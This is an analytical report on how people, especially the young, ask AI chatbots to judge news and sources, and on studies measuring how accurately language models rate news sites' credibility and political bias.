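The Reuters Institute, a research centre at Oxford, bases its annual Digital News Report on a YouGov survey, which in 2026 covered almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) finds that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, though only 1% call AI their main source. Of those who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions, 35% get the latest news, and 33% ask the chatbot to assess the reliability of a news source. That last group is about 3% of everyone surveyed. It leaves out people who ask only about other sources, such as health sites, scientific studies or online shops, so the share who ask chatbots to judge credibility is probably a good deal higher.

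Asking a chatbot about a source's reliability is relatively common in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is low, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. People there may have good reason to want a second opinion on what their newspapers print. A chatbot's verdict could well be an improvement if the alternative is believing a captured press or believing nothing.

A question's format can change these figures more than a year of growth does. In February, 13% of US adults told Pew that they use chatbots to get news. In August, Pew asked how often people get news from chatbots, and 35% gave an answer other than "never" (Haner, 2026, *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*). Six months of growth can't explain most of that gap, because 25% had already given such an answer in 2025. The likelier explanation is the 20% who answered "rarely" in August, many of whom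 may not think of news as something they use a chatbot for and would leave it out when asked about their uses.

Differences of this kind can also make two good surveys appear to conflict. Tobitt (2026) notes in *Publishing trends for 2026* that the Reuters Institute found no change over the past year in US use of chatbots for news. Haner reports Pew data showing a rise from 9% to 15% in the share of US adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes. Both may be right, because the Institute counts weekly use, while Pew lets respondents decide what "sometimes" means. Pew also did its fieldwork two months after the Institute published its results.

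### What conversation logs show

Chat logs show what people asked without relying on their memory. OpenAI used a language model to sort a random selection of ChatGPT messages up to June 2025 into Asking, Doing and Expressing. The model classed 49% as Asking, and OpenAI concluded that people value ChatGPT most as an advisor. But *Asking, Doing, or Expressing?* quotes the definition of Asking as "seeking information or clarification to inform a decision". That covers both a question about train times and a request to judge a cancer website, so the 49% doesn't measure how often people delegate judgement.

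*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, looked for harm to users rather than for how often they delegate judgement. One category of harm was reality distortion, in which a user comes away with a distorted picture of the world. The study found severe potential for this in 0.076% of conversations and evidence that it had happened in 0.048% (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%). It found evidence of distorted actions in 0.018% and detected no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted. By the study's calculation, 0.076% would still be about 76,000 conversations a day for a chatbot that has 100 million daily.

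Rates also differ between subjects. Software development and similar technical work carries minimal risk, and software alone accounts for about 40% of use, so the rate in riskier subjects must be above average. A more serious limitation is that researchers can find only the evidence that users type. If someone accepts a false verdict and later repeats it to other people, the log doesn't show it. And a person who asks whether a site is reliable, gets a sound answer and believes it has delegated judgement without any distortion, so the study's rates would be low even if delegation were very common.

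### Asking Grok whether a post is true

Requests to Grok on X are public, which gives researchers an unusually good view of people asking for verdicts. For *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) collected 47,899 requests, a 10% random sample of replies from January and February 2026 that tagged Grok and contained a phrase such as "is this true" or "factcheck this". They also cite Renault and colleagues, who counted 1,555,275 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and to Perplexity, an AI search service with its own X account, between February and September 2025.

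Some of these requests aren't sincere. Wack and Warren used a language model to classify the queries, and it labelled 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Spot checks showed that some users had tagged Grok to mock the post's author. Renault and colleagues excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so the share of insincere requests is uncertain. Still, a researcher who counts every "is this true" as delegation will overstate how often users delegate.

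People who ask Grok about a post are often doubting something accurate. Of the posts on which it gave a true or false verdict, Grok rated 51.4% true. Wack and Warren checked a sample of verdicts against a Perplexity model, whose verdicts matched 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. A verdict can therefore save someone from rejecting a true post as well as from believing a false one. X's own correction scheme, Community Notes, does little about wrongly rejected posts, because volunteers write and rate the notes but X displays only those that flag a post as misleading. Only 3.3% of the posts people asked Grok about carried a displayed note, so most people who asked had no note to consult, which is one of the stronger cases for delegating the judgement.

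How good a case it is depends on whether Grok is right. Renault and colleagues had three professional fact-checkers rate 188 posts. An earlier version, Grok-3, agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 59.3% of the time. On posts like these, a person who consulted a randomly chosen professional would have met nearly as much disagreement.

However, Grok often omits sources, which professional fact-checkers normally list. In Wack and Warren's data, 30.4% of its answers named or linked a source, 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches, and 9.8% gave a verdict with no evidence. To check most of these answers, a user would have had to find sources independently.

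Heavy reliance on Grok seems to be unusual. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users made only one request to it. The true share is probably lower, because a sample can include one of a person's requests and miss the rest. These people could also be asking other chatbots in private. Posts on X seldom reveal the writer's age, so it is hard to tell from this research whether younger people ask for verdicts more often.

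### What people do with the answer

The Reuters Institute asked people in 27 markets how often they click through from a chatbot to the original news source. Those who said always or often made up 4% of all respondents, or about 44% of the 9% who used chatbots for news. In the browsing records Pew examined, people clicked a source inside Google's AI summary on 1% of visits.

The comparison is rough because one figure counts people and the other counts visits, and because people who seek out news from a chatbot tend to be keen readers of news. The Institute also warns that people may misremember how often they click or give the answer that sounds responsible. Browsing records, by contrast, can understate checking, because they count someone as not having clicked a source in the summary even if that person distrusted the summary and opened an ordinary link further down or asked a colleague.

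Chatbot users who click through are more likely than users of search engines or social media to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. Some people who ask a chatbot for news are evidently still judging the answer for themselves.

### Whether younger people delegate more

Sapienza University said that the tendency to delegate judgement exists "especially among younger generations". It gave no figures for any age group, and its comparison of models with human evaluators could not have supplied them. Recording the participants' ages would not have shown who would rather ask a machine, though it might have shown that younger people judge sites differently. The only paper listed under the statement is a 2024 article on the simplification of language on social media. The claim may be right, but it needs support from other research.

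Several surveys show that younger people use AI platforms more. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,458 US teenagers and their parents in September and October 2025. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026) reported figures for younger children from Common Sense Media, which advises families on media and technology.

| Survey | Question | Result by age |
|---|---|---|
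| Gottfried and colleagues, US, February 2026 | Ever use chatbots | 66% at 18–29, 61% at 30–49, 42% at 50–64, 23% at 65 and over |
| Reuters Institute, 48 markets, 2026 | Use chatbots for news each week | 17% in the youngest group, 5% in the oldest |
| Pew Research Center, US, autumn 2025 | Have used chatbots to search for information; for schoolwork; for news | 57%, 54% and about 20% at 13–17 |
| Common Sense Media, reported by Chatterjee, 2026 | Have used a chatbot | Nearly half at 9–12, nearly three-quarters by 13 |

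The rows aren't directly comparable. "Have used" includes a teenager who tried a chatbot once in 2024. Ipsos, which ran the fieldwork for Pew's survey of teenagers, recruited them through their parents, so some may have been reluctant to describe all their habits.

Whether people use chatbots varies with age much more than what they use them for. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, about half of adults under 50 search for information with a chatbot, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and 20% of those 65 and over. Dividing each figure by the share of that age group who use chatbots shows that roughly 80% of chatbot users under 50 search for information this way, compared with 88% of those aged 50 to 64 and 87% of those 65 and over. Older users are therefore at least as likely as younger ones to look things up with a chatbot.

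The Reuters Institute's chapter doesn't split by age the 33% who ask about a source's reliability, and nobody has published such a breakdown from these surveys. If the figure is the same at every age, about 5.6% of the youngest group and about 1.7% of the oldest would ask a chatbot to assess a news source. Older users would have to be more than three times as likely to ask as younger users to close that gap. So a larger share of young people probably delegate judgement, simply because more of them use the systems. These surveys don't show whether a young user hands over judgement more readily than an older user.

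### When the wording changes the finding

In a survey by the Knight Foundation and Ipsos, 48% of high-school respondents who used chatbots said they felt freer to speak to them than to the people in their lives. *Young people trust AI more than the people in their lives* (Werdmuller, October 2026) gives this finding in its text, but above it reports a different one, that 48% of young people who use AI trust it more than the humans around them.

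Young people can feel free to talk to a chatbot without trusting its answers. Werdmuller attributes the result to young people's fear of being judged by others, which would make a chatbot attractive even if they thought its answers were poor. The Knight Foundation's *Young People and the Future of Free Expression* (2026) likewise groups chatbots with the home as private places where young people feel most free, and doesn't mention trust in the chatbots' answers. A survey about trust would need a question such as "If a chatbot and your teacher gave you different answers about a news story, which would you believe?"

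The Knight Foundation published a second survey on the same day that is easy to confuse with the first. *The Future of the First Amendment* (2026) covers a representative sample of 1,051 US adults aged 18 to 29, a different group from the high-school students behind the 48% figure. Ipsos questioned the adults in March and April. They were cautious about AI, and few supported unrestricted access to AI tools.

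A finding from OpenAI's log study has been reworded in a similar way. Gizmodo reported that 46% of the messages came from users aged 18 to 25, and that the study excluded anyone under 18. Campaign Asia's *ChatGPT use is shifting from work to daily life, study finds* said instead that 46% of users were under 25. The two shares would be equal only if young adults and older adults sent the same number of messages on average. If young adults sent twice as many each, they would account for 46% of messages but only about 30% of users.

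Even a properly worded survey question about trust can mislead when younger people use chatbots more. The Reuters Institute found that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. If those rates held in both the youngest and oldest groups, about 22% of the youngest group, where 17% are users, would express trust, compared with about 18% of the oldest, where 5% are users. The survey would find young people more trusting even though young and old users trusted chatbots equally. The difference also would not show that using chatbots creates trust, because people who already trust them are more likely to start using them.

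### Why a correlation with critical thinking doesn't settle it

Gerlich's 2025 study of 666 people linked frequent AI use to weaker critical thinking. Participants aged 17 to 25 depended on AI tools more and had lower critical-thinking scores than older participants. These differences alone do not show that AI is eroding young people's ability to think.

The same pattern could appear even if AI had no effect on critical thinking. Suppose 100 younger people average 60 points on a test of critical thinking and 100 older people average 70, because they have had more education and experience. Within each age group, heavy and light users of AI have the same average score. If 80 of the younger people and 20 of the older ones are heavy users, the heavy users will average 62 points overall and the light users 68. An analyst who ignored age would find that heavy users think less critically, even though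 the difference is entirely due to age.

Comparing people of the same age rules out age as the explanation for a link between AI use and weak critical thinking, but other explanations remain. Weak critical thinking may lead to AI use rather than result from it. Conscientious students may also both practise critical thinking and avoid shortcuts. A survey taken at a single time can find a statistical link through cognitive offloading whether AI use or weak critical thinking came first. Experiments that assign AI use at random, as some classroom studies do, can rule out these alternatives.

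Gerlich's study does give a reason to investigate further. Its survey results are roughly what we would expect if AI use weakened critical thinking, and more so in people still learning it. But several less worrying explanations would produce much the same results.

### Age, generation and amount of use

When a 19-year-old asks a chatbot what to believe, at least three explanations are possible. She may do it because she is young and has little experience of judging sources, in which case she will probably do it less at 35. She may belong to a generation that grew up asking machines and will keep the habit for life. Or the cause may be heavy use, in which case a 60-year-old who used chatbots as much would do the same.

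A single survey can't separate age from generation, because everyone who is 19 in 2026 was born in 2006 or 2007. Comparisons over time help somewhat. Gottfried and colleagues report that chatbot use among Americans in their 30s and 40s has risen steeply and now matches that of younger adults, although Pew changed the question for 2026, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. OpenAI's researchers noticed that the age gaps in ChatGPT use had narrowed somewhat in the months before mid-2025, and the Reuters Institute found that chatbot use for news grew most among people aged 25 to 34. This pattern looks more like young people taking up a technology first than a lasting difference between generations. But these findings are about how much people use chatbots, and the habit of asking them for verdicts could change differently.

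If people hand over judgement to chatbots because they are inexperienced, schools are the obvious place to act. But if the cause is heavy use, a programme for teenagers will miss adults who use chatbots heavily, such as a 45-year-old office worker.

### Signs of scepticism among the young

Younger Americans use AI the most but have a poor opinion of its effect on society. In Gottfried and colleagues' survey, 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 14% expected a positive one. Among those aged 65 and over, 35% expected a negative effect. Older people were more often unsure, which explains some of the difference, but the young are still more negative when unsure respondents are excluded, by about 52% to 44%.

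Teenagers also doubt some of AI's specific abilities. Jungco reports in *Over Half of US Teens Use AI for Schoolwork, Pew Data Shows* that roughly half think AI would make worse hiring decisions than people, and that teenagers also expect it to be worse at diagnosing medical conditions. When Common Sense Media asked teenagers which skills matter most for the future, 50% named fact-checking and critical thinking. Of those who use AI, 66% said it helps them understand schoolwork and not just finish it faster.

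These answers make it hard to call young people naive about AI, but they don't show that young people check what it tells them. Someone can believe that AI will destroy jobs and still accept its summary of a court case, and a student who values fact-checking may skip it the night before a deadline. Haner's finding that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes is better evidence of checking, since people have to compare an answer with something to notice an error. But they may be comparing it only with what they already believe, and the figure covers adults of all ages.

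People who are confident using chatbots may be better at spotting a bad answer, or they may be quicker to assume that they would have spotted it. About three in ten adults under 30 are extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, compared with 6% of those aged 65 and over. Most of the older group don't use chatbots, so it is fairer to compare only users, among whom the figures are roughly 45% and 26%.

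### A study that could settle the question

A better study would begin by counting the occasions on which people could have judged a claim themselves. Logs can't do this, because they contain only the claims that someone brought to a chatbot. Researchers could recruit a random sample of people aged 13 to 80 and message them at random times over several weeks, asking whether they had recently met a claim or source they were unsure about and what they did. The possible answers would include ignoring it, searching the web, asking a person, asking an AI platform for facts, and asking it for a verdict. The delegation rate is then

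delegation rate = verdicts requested and relied on ÷ occasions for judgement

A heavy user who comes across ten doubtful claims a day and asks a chatbot to judge one of them has a delegation rate of 10%. A light user who comes across two a week and delegates one has a rate of 50%, though she appears far less often in chatbot logs.

With the participants' consent, the researchers would also record their chatbot conversations and browsing, to see whether those who said they had checked an answer had done so. Each participant would then assess the same set of unfamiliar websites, and could use a chatbot if they wished. Using the same websites would help separate the effect of age from that of subject, since teenagers may meet doubtful claims about celebrities and homework while pensioners meet them about medicines, and people of any age may hand over more judgement on some subjects than on others.

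To separate the effects of age and amount of use, the researchers would find light users in every age group, give a randomly chosen half free access to a chatbot for six months, and encourage that half to use it. If delegation on the website task rose by a similar amount at every age, heavier use would partly explain young people's behaviour. If it rose mainly among teenagers, they would be more susceptible than older users to the same exposure.

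Separating the effects of age from those of generation would take years of following the same people and recruiting a new group of 19-year-olds each year. If participants delegated less as they grew older, and each new group started at about the same rate, inexperience would be the best explanation. If participants kept their habits while each new group started at a higher rate, the pattern would suggest a generational change. The two effects still could not be separated completely, because age equals the current year minus the year of birth, and the systems will be changing throughout the study. Researchers would have to add an assumption, such as treating people born two years apart as the same generation.

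The stronger version of the Sapienza claim would hold if younger people delegated more of their judgements than older people who used AI platforms equally often and faced the same task. If the difference disappeared at equal levels of use, the warning would apply to heavy users of any age.

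## Testing how a model judges sources and whether its answers hold up

When people rely on a model to judge credibility, the number of false beliefs they form depends partly on how often the model is wrong. To isolate the model's judgement of sources, some researchers have models rate large numbers of websites and compare the ratings with those of professional raters. Others check the claims and citations in finished answers, which comes closer to testing what a user receives.

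### Six models and 2,286 news sites

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments that the Sapienza statement describes. The researchers downloaded the homepages of English-language news sites and stripped out scripts, menus and styling, which left mainly headlines and descriptions. They asked each of six models to label the site "reliable" or "unreliable", place it on a left–right scale, and list keywords explaining the decision. The prompt did not define reliability. The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 2. All six gave usable output for 2,286 sites.

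The main benchmark was a set of ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose journalists rate news sites on criteria such as editorial standards, corrections and disclosure of ownership. NewsGuard rated 1,188 of the sites reliable and 1,098 unreliable. Depending on the model, the models labeled 85% to 97% of the unreliable sites unreliable. They did worse on the reliable sites. Llama 4 Maverick labeled 35% of these unreliable and GPT-4o mini 32%, substantially more than the other four models.

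Media Bias/Fact Check, another rating service, rated 916 of the same sites on a scale that includes a medium category. The models often agreed with more than 90% of its ratings for sites of high or low credibility. But Llama 4 Maverick labeled 77% of the medium sites unreliable and GPT-4o mini labeled 75% unreliable, while Gemini divided them more evenly. A medium site has no correct yes-or-no label, so these figures show how strict each model is more than how well it judges.

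The design of the test may explain some of the rejections. Loru and colleagues acknowledge that a homepage seldom shows how an outlet handles corrections, and a model given no definition of reliability may apply a stricter standard than NewsGuard's. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* instead builds its prompts from the criteria that professional fact-checkers use. This is a better way to find out what a model can do, although a question that leaves reliability undefined is closer to what a user would type.

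### How much a model gets from the web address

In another test, the models received only a site's web address. Loru and colleagues compared the results using the F1 score, which combines two measures. If the task is to find unreliable sites, precision is the share of flagged sites that really are unreliable, and recall is the share of unreliable sites that the model flags. Then:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

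The F1 score is 1 when precision and recall are both perfect and falls sharply if either is poor. Suppose a model classifies 100 unreliable and 100 reliable sites, and flags 95 of the unreliable ones and 35 of the reliable ones as unreliable. Its precision is 95/130, or 0.73, its recall is 0.95, and its F1 is 0.83.

Gemini scored 0.86 with the homepage and 0.78 with the address alone. GPT-4o mini scored 0.79 and 0.77, so seeing the page helped it very little. These scores are less impressive than they look because, in a sample divided this evenly, a program that called every site unreliable would have an F1 of about 0.65 for finding unreliable sites.

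The most likely explanation is that the models had learned many of these outlets' reputations from what other people wrote about them in the training text. Loru and colleagues take this as a sign that the models may be recalling reputations rather than evaluating the outlets. For well-known outlets, recall is reasonable. A librarian doesn't reread Reuters each time someone asks about it, and what outsiders have written over many years is usually better evidence than a homepage, which the owner controls.

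The method fails for sites that are new, obscure or under new ownership, and it could also fail if someone puts a trusted name on false material. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) found that vision-language models, which process images as well as text, associate news brands with certain levels of credibility. It warns that people could exploit these associations to make unreliable content seem credible or to suppress content, though its evidence covers only eight outlets. A good test of judgement would use sites launched after the model's training ended, whose addresses reveal very little.

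### Fifty people and a chain of agents

To compare models with people, Loru and colleagues gave both the same procedure and the same six criteria:

- author accountability: whether the site names its authors and gives their background
- factual accuracy: whether the content is accurate and free of misleading information
- language manipulation: whether the site uses emotional or exaggerated language
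- ownership transparency: whether it declares who owns and funds it
- perspective diversity: whether it presents varied views without political bias
- writing professionalism: whether the writing is grammatical, clear and consistent

In the machine evaluation, several agents split the work, each a copy of Gemini 2.0 Flash. One agent chose five criteria and ranked them before it received any of the site's content. Two more downloaded the homepage and up to two articles. Five others each scored the site from 1 to 5 on one criterion and wrote an assessment, and a final agent turned the assessments into a verdict.

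The 50 people were Italian speakers with an average age of 28 and no training in assessing sources. Each person also chose and ranked five criteria, then browsed six Italian news sites, reading up to two articles on each, and scored the sites. Together they judged 37 sites. The agent procedure could not be run on ten of these, mainly because the sites blocked the downloads, so the comparison covers 27.

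The agents identified every unreliable site but often rejected reliable ones, and they were less accurate than the models in the English-language test. People accepted the sites NewsGuard rated reliable and those it rated unreliable at about the same rate. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable. Because the agents rejected so many sites, their perfect record on unreliable ones is less impressive than it sounds, since an agent that rejected everything would have the same record.

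Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently put ownership transparency in their top three, but people rarely chose it and often ranked it last. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

These rankings support relying on models to judge credibility at least as much as they count against it. Professional raters look at who owns a site, and a dishonest site can easily copy a polished style. Loru and colleagues suggest that people ranked accuracy first because they understood the content and reasoned about it, whereas the models relied on word associations. But both groups chose their criteria before looking at any site, so the rankings can't show how either would judge accuracy.

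The test probably makes people look worse at judging sites than they are. Participants had a session of 15 to 20 minutes, or about three minutes per site at most, and were told to browse the site itself. Someone at home could look up what others say about it. Still, many people judge a site by glancing at it, and a model would help them recognise unreliable ones. Whether it would improve their verdicts overall depends on how many reliable sites it would lead them to reject.

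### When most sites are reliable

Nearly half the sites in the English-language sample were unreliable. The share is probably much lower among the sites people ordinarily come across, so a model's warning about one of those sites would be more likely to be a false alarm.

Suppose 90 sites in 100 are reliable, and a model wrongly flags 35% of the reliable sites and correctly flags 95% of the unreliable ones. It will flag 31.5 reliable sites and 9.5 unreliable ones, so about 77% of the 41 flagged sites are reliable. The table repeats the calculation for other proportions of reliable sites.

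| Share of sites that are reliable | Sites flagged per 100 | Flags that are wrong | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65 | 27% | 7% |
| 70% | 53 | 46% | 3% |
| 90% | 41 | 77% | 1% |
| 98% | 36 | 95% | 0.2% |

The model is the same in every row, but its F1 for finding unreliable sites would be 0.83 in the first row and 0.37 in the third, so an F1 from a balanced sample is a poor guide to how the model will perform elsewhere. When 90% of sites are reliable, a verdict of "reliable" is right about 99 times in 100, but a verdict of "unreliable" is wrong more than half the time, so a user should trust the first much more than the second.

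Overall accuracy is a poor guide here because it treats accepting a bad site and rejecting a good one as equal errors. If 90 of 100 sites are reliable, this model judges 68 correctly, compared with 90 for someone who trusts every site and about 50 for someone who tosses a coin. But the person who trusts every site accepts all ten bad ones, while the model's user accepts at most one. Compared with trusting every site, following the model avoids 9.5 bad sites and loses 31.5 good ones on average, so it is better only if accepting a bad site does more than 3.3 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That seems likely for medical advice, especially if another good site is easy to find, but it is less clear for a town's only newspaper.

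The 35% comes from the strictest of the six models. If a model rejected 10% of reliable sites, about half of its flags would be wrong in the 90% case. People also tend to ask about sources they already doubt, so the upper rows of the table, where fewer sites are reliable, fit their questions better. For example, Grok rated only about half the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true. False alarms matter most if a platform applies such judgements to every page it retrieves, because users will never learn which good sources it left out.

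### Finding out which cues a model relies on

Loru and colleagues used the models' keywords as evidence of how the models reach their verdicts. The keywords given to explain favourable verdicts were about neutrality and transparency, while those for unfavourable verdicts included "misinformation" and "conspiracy". Among the keywords taken from the homepages, "local news" was typical of sites rated reliable, and "trump", "biden" and "deep state" were typical of sites rated unreliable. Keywords that only summarised the content were similar for both groups, which suggests that the sites covered much the same subjects in different ways.

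This evidence is indirect because the keyword "misinformation" mostly restates the verdict, and a word that a model lists as decisive may not have influenced its decision. The finding that right-leaning keywords cluster around unreliable sites is also partly circular. Each keyword's political position came from the positions of the sites it appeared with, which the models themselves had assigned.

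Changing only one feature would be more informative. For instance, a tester could add "deep state" to a headline on a respected local paper's homepage and ask the model for a new verdict. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) does this with the number and origin of news reports. It tests whether a model can distinguish three independent reports from one report that three outlets have copied.

Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and Microsoft's phi4, accepted more claims when copies of a report came from three outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted no claims based on a single report or three copies from one outlet, but it accepted 71% when the copies came from three outlets. Phi4 accepted 21% with a single report, 62% with three copies from one outlet, and 90% with copies from three outlets. Neither kind of repetition changed Gemini Pro's acceptance rate. When the researchers added a note that the copies had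 a single source, Gemini Pro's acceptance rate fell to zero, while Llama 3.2 still accepted 74% of claims and phi4 82%.

Gemini Pro followed notes about where reports came from, even when the text of the reports suggested otherwise. It accepted every claim backed by three differently worded reports, but only 36% of the claims once a note described the reports as rewrites of one story. A mistaken note could therefore make it reject true news. For users, this matters mainly with lists of citations like the one in the boxing case, where several links led back to one joke. Some models can discount such copies, but others treat them as confirmation.

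A story's genre can also affect whether a model judges it to be true. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) found that some frontier models were substantially more likely to label real entertainment stories fake than real hard news. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to act as an expert on entertainment greatly reduced these errors without detectably reducing its ability to identify fake stories, but the same instruction hardly helped GPT-5.2. A correction that works on one model therefore needs to be tested separately on others.

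### Whether other studies agree

Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, gave nine models the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1, or −1 for an unknown site. The figures here are from the paper's 2025 revision, which tested models released in 2024. Agreement was measured with Spearman's correlation, which compares how two raters rank the sites. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.50 with expert ratings and 0.79 with each other.

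Asking a second chatbot about a site is weaker confirmation than it seems. The models probably learned from much of the same text, as Yang and Menczer suggest, so they will tend to share mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's address, for the Animal Legal Defense Fund's.

In one test of nine models, the larger ones were more likely to decline to rate a site, while the smaller ones made more errors. Only 41% of the sites got a rating from all nine. Prama and Islam found the same difference between large and small models in *Evaluating Credibility and Political Bias in LLMs for News Outlets in Bangladesh*, which tested nine models on Bangladesh's 20 most popular outlets. A model that knows nothing about a site should decline to rate it, but this means readers in some countries can't get a rating even for a major newspaper.

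A later study, *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026), found much closer agreement with experts. Three open models, Llama 3.3 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-OSS 120B, rated 27 American and 20 German outlets. Their ratings correlated with those of Media Bias/Fact Check at 0.80 to 0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86 to 0.93 for the German ones. Rewording the prompt, or translating it between English and German, had little effect on accuracy.

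This doesn't establish that models have improved. The 47 outlets were prominent enough to appear in opinion surveys, whereas the earlier list of 7,523 included many obscure ones. Prominent outlets may be easier to rate, although Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its ratings. The models may also have memorised the experts' ratings. GPT-OSS mentioned Media Bias/Fact Check or AllSides, a service that rates political bias, in 1.8% of its explanations, and Llama did so occasionally. A model that repeats expert ratings is useful to someone asking about an outlet that experts have rated, but this doesn't show that it can judge an obscure health site that nobody has reviewed.

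A model's ratings can also correlate highly with experts' ratings even if it wrongly rejects many outlets. If it ranks every outlet in the same order as the experts but applies a stricter standard for calling one reliable, its rank correlation will be perfect and it will still reject good outlets. Studies that report only correlations can't rule out the problem that the Sapienza group found.

All these comparisons take professional ratings as the standard. *Brand-as-Memory* cautions that Media Bias/Fact Check is contested and centred on English-language media, and it treats agreement with the service as agreement with one professional standard. Yang and Menczer reduced their dependence on any single rater by using a list that combines six highly consistent sets of ratings. A bigger limitation is the age of the rating studies, which used models from 2025 or earlier. The leading platforms have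 replaced their models several times since, so the percentages are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does today.

### More errors against right-leaning outlets

Loru and colleagues tested whether the models' errors depended on an outlet's politics by repeatedly drawing 40 sites from each combination of NewsGuard's political and reliability labels. Among outlets that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models rated right-leaning ones unreliable more often than centrist or left-leaning ones.

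Yang and Menczer found a similar tilt by a different method. They took 2,683 sites whose political leaning they could infer from the party registration of the Twitter users who shared them, and subtracted the experts' rating of each site from the model's. In seven of the nine models, left-leaning sites came out significantly better than right-leaning ones. (The paper's abstract attributes the bias to all nine, but the results for GPT-4 and o1-mini were not statistically significant.)

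Several things could explain why models' credibility ratings look left-leaning. Extremist language and false claims often occur together in the training text, and Loru and colleagues think models may overgeneralise from this and associate legitimate conservative journalism with falsehood. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest instead that models pick up a pattern in the experts' ratings. Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of American outlets correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in them and 0.77 with Independents', but did not correlate significantly with Republicans'. A model that reproduced the experts' ratings accurately would therefore look left-leaning compared with the public.

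That may well explain the results of Wenzel Neves and colleagues, but it can't explain the other two studies, because both measured how far the models departed from expert ratings. NewsGuard had approved the right-leaning outlets that the models wrongly rejected.

Another possibility is that reliable right-leaning outlets are closer to the borderline between reliable and unreliable. NewsGuard scores sites from 0 to 100, but the Sapienza comparison used only the reliability label based on that score. If reliable conservative outlets tended to score around 70 and reliable liberal ones around 90, a strict model would reject more of the conservative outlets even if politics had no effect on its ratings. Researchers could check this by comparing outlets with the same score. Yang and Menczer found a political tilt in finer-grained ratings, which suggests that closeness to the borderline is not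 the whole explanation.

Instructions can change a model's political bias. When told they were Republicans, all nine models favoured right-leaning sites. In the role of an Independent, five showed no significant bias and four favoured left-leaning sites, compared with seven by default. The Independent ratings were also closer to the experts' ratings than the default ones were. Developers therefore have a simple way to reduce the bias. The finding also suggests that a platform that adapts to its users' politics could give a conservative and a liberal different ratings of the same newspaper.

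### How to audit a finished answer

Users usually get a few paragraphs of claims with links rather than just a rating. An auditor has to check both whether each claim is true and whether its link supports it, because either can hold without the other.

| | The cited page supports the claim | The cited page doesn't support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is true | The answer is sound | The reader can't confirm it from the link |
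| The claim is false | The system relied on a bad source | The system misread the page or invented the claim |

The boxing answer belongs in the lower left because the Facebook post did declare a winner. An auditor who checked only whether citations matched their claims would have passed it.

A careful audit might go as follows:

1. Collect questions that people really ask, including requests for verdicts, and settle the list before looking at any answers.
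2. Put each question to the public version of the service several times, and save the answers with their dates, because they vary and the service will change.
3. Split each answer into separate claims and check them against evidence found independently of the answer.
4. Open every link. Record whether the page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is an original report or a copy of another source already on the list.
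5. Note what the answer leaves out, and whether its tone is more confident than the evidence allows.
6. Have two people grade a sample separately and report how often they agree.
7. Grade what the same person would have found without the service, such as the first page of ordinary search results.

An auditor can summarise a model's citations with two percentages, the share of claims that have a supporting citation and the share of citations that support the claim beside them. If an answer makes ten claims and cites one source for each of eight, and six of those sources support their claims, the figures are 60% and 75%. A service can raise the second figure by citing less, so an auditor should report both.

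A BBC/EBU toolkit that accompanies the audit described below lists further faults to look for, including invented links, misattributed syndicated stories and answers that change with the wording of the question. Most users would not catch these themselves. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

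### The broadcasters' audit of news answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is one of the largest audits of this kind. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran it with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists graded 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions to a source's reporting.

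| Assistant | Answers with any significant issue | Answers with a significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The 45% includes answers that were true but gave no source or cited a page that didn't support them, so it is not an error rate. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of answers, and significant gaps in context affected 14%. Gemini raises the average considerably, since the other three assistants had significant issues in about 34% of their answers.

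One answer from Gemini combined the faults. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from a satirical radio segment as fact, altered a quotation from it, and linked to a British newspaper's video that contained none of the information in the answer.

The results depended heavily on the question. For "Is Trump starting a trade war?", 48% of answers had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The figure was 40% for "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", which asks for a verdict. The 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, and a different 30 could have changed the headline figure by many points. Assistants refused to answer only 17 of a larger set of 3,113 questions, which included some added by individual broadcasters.

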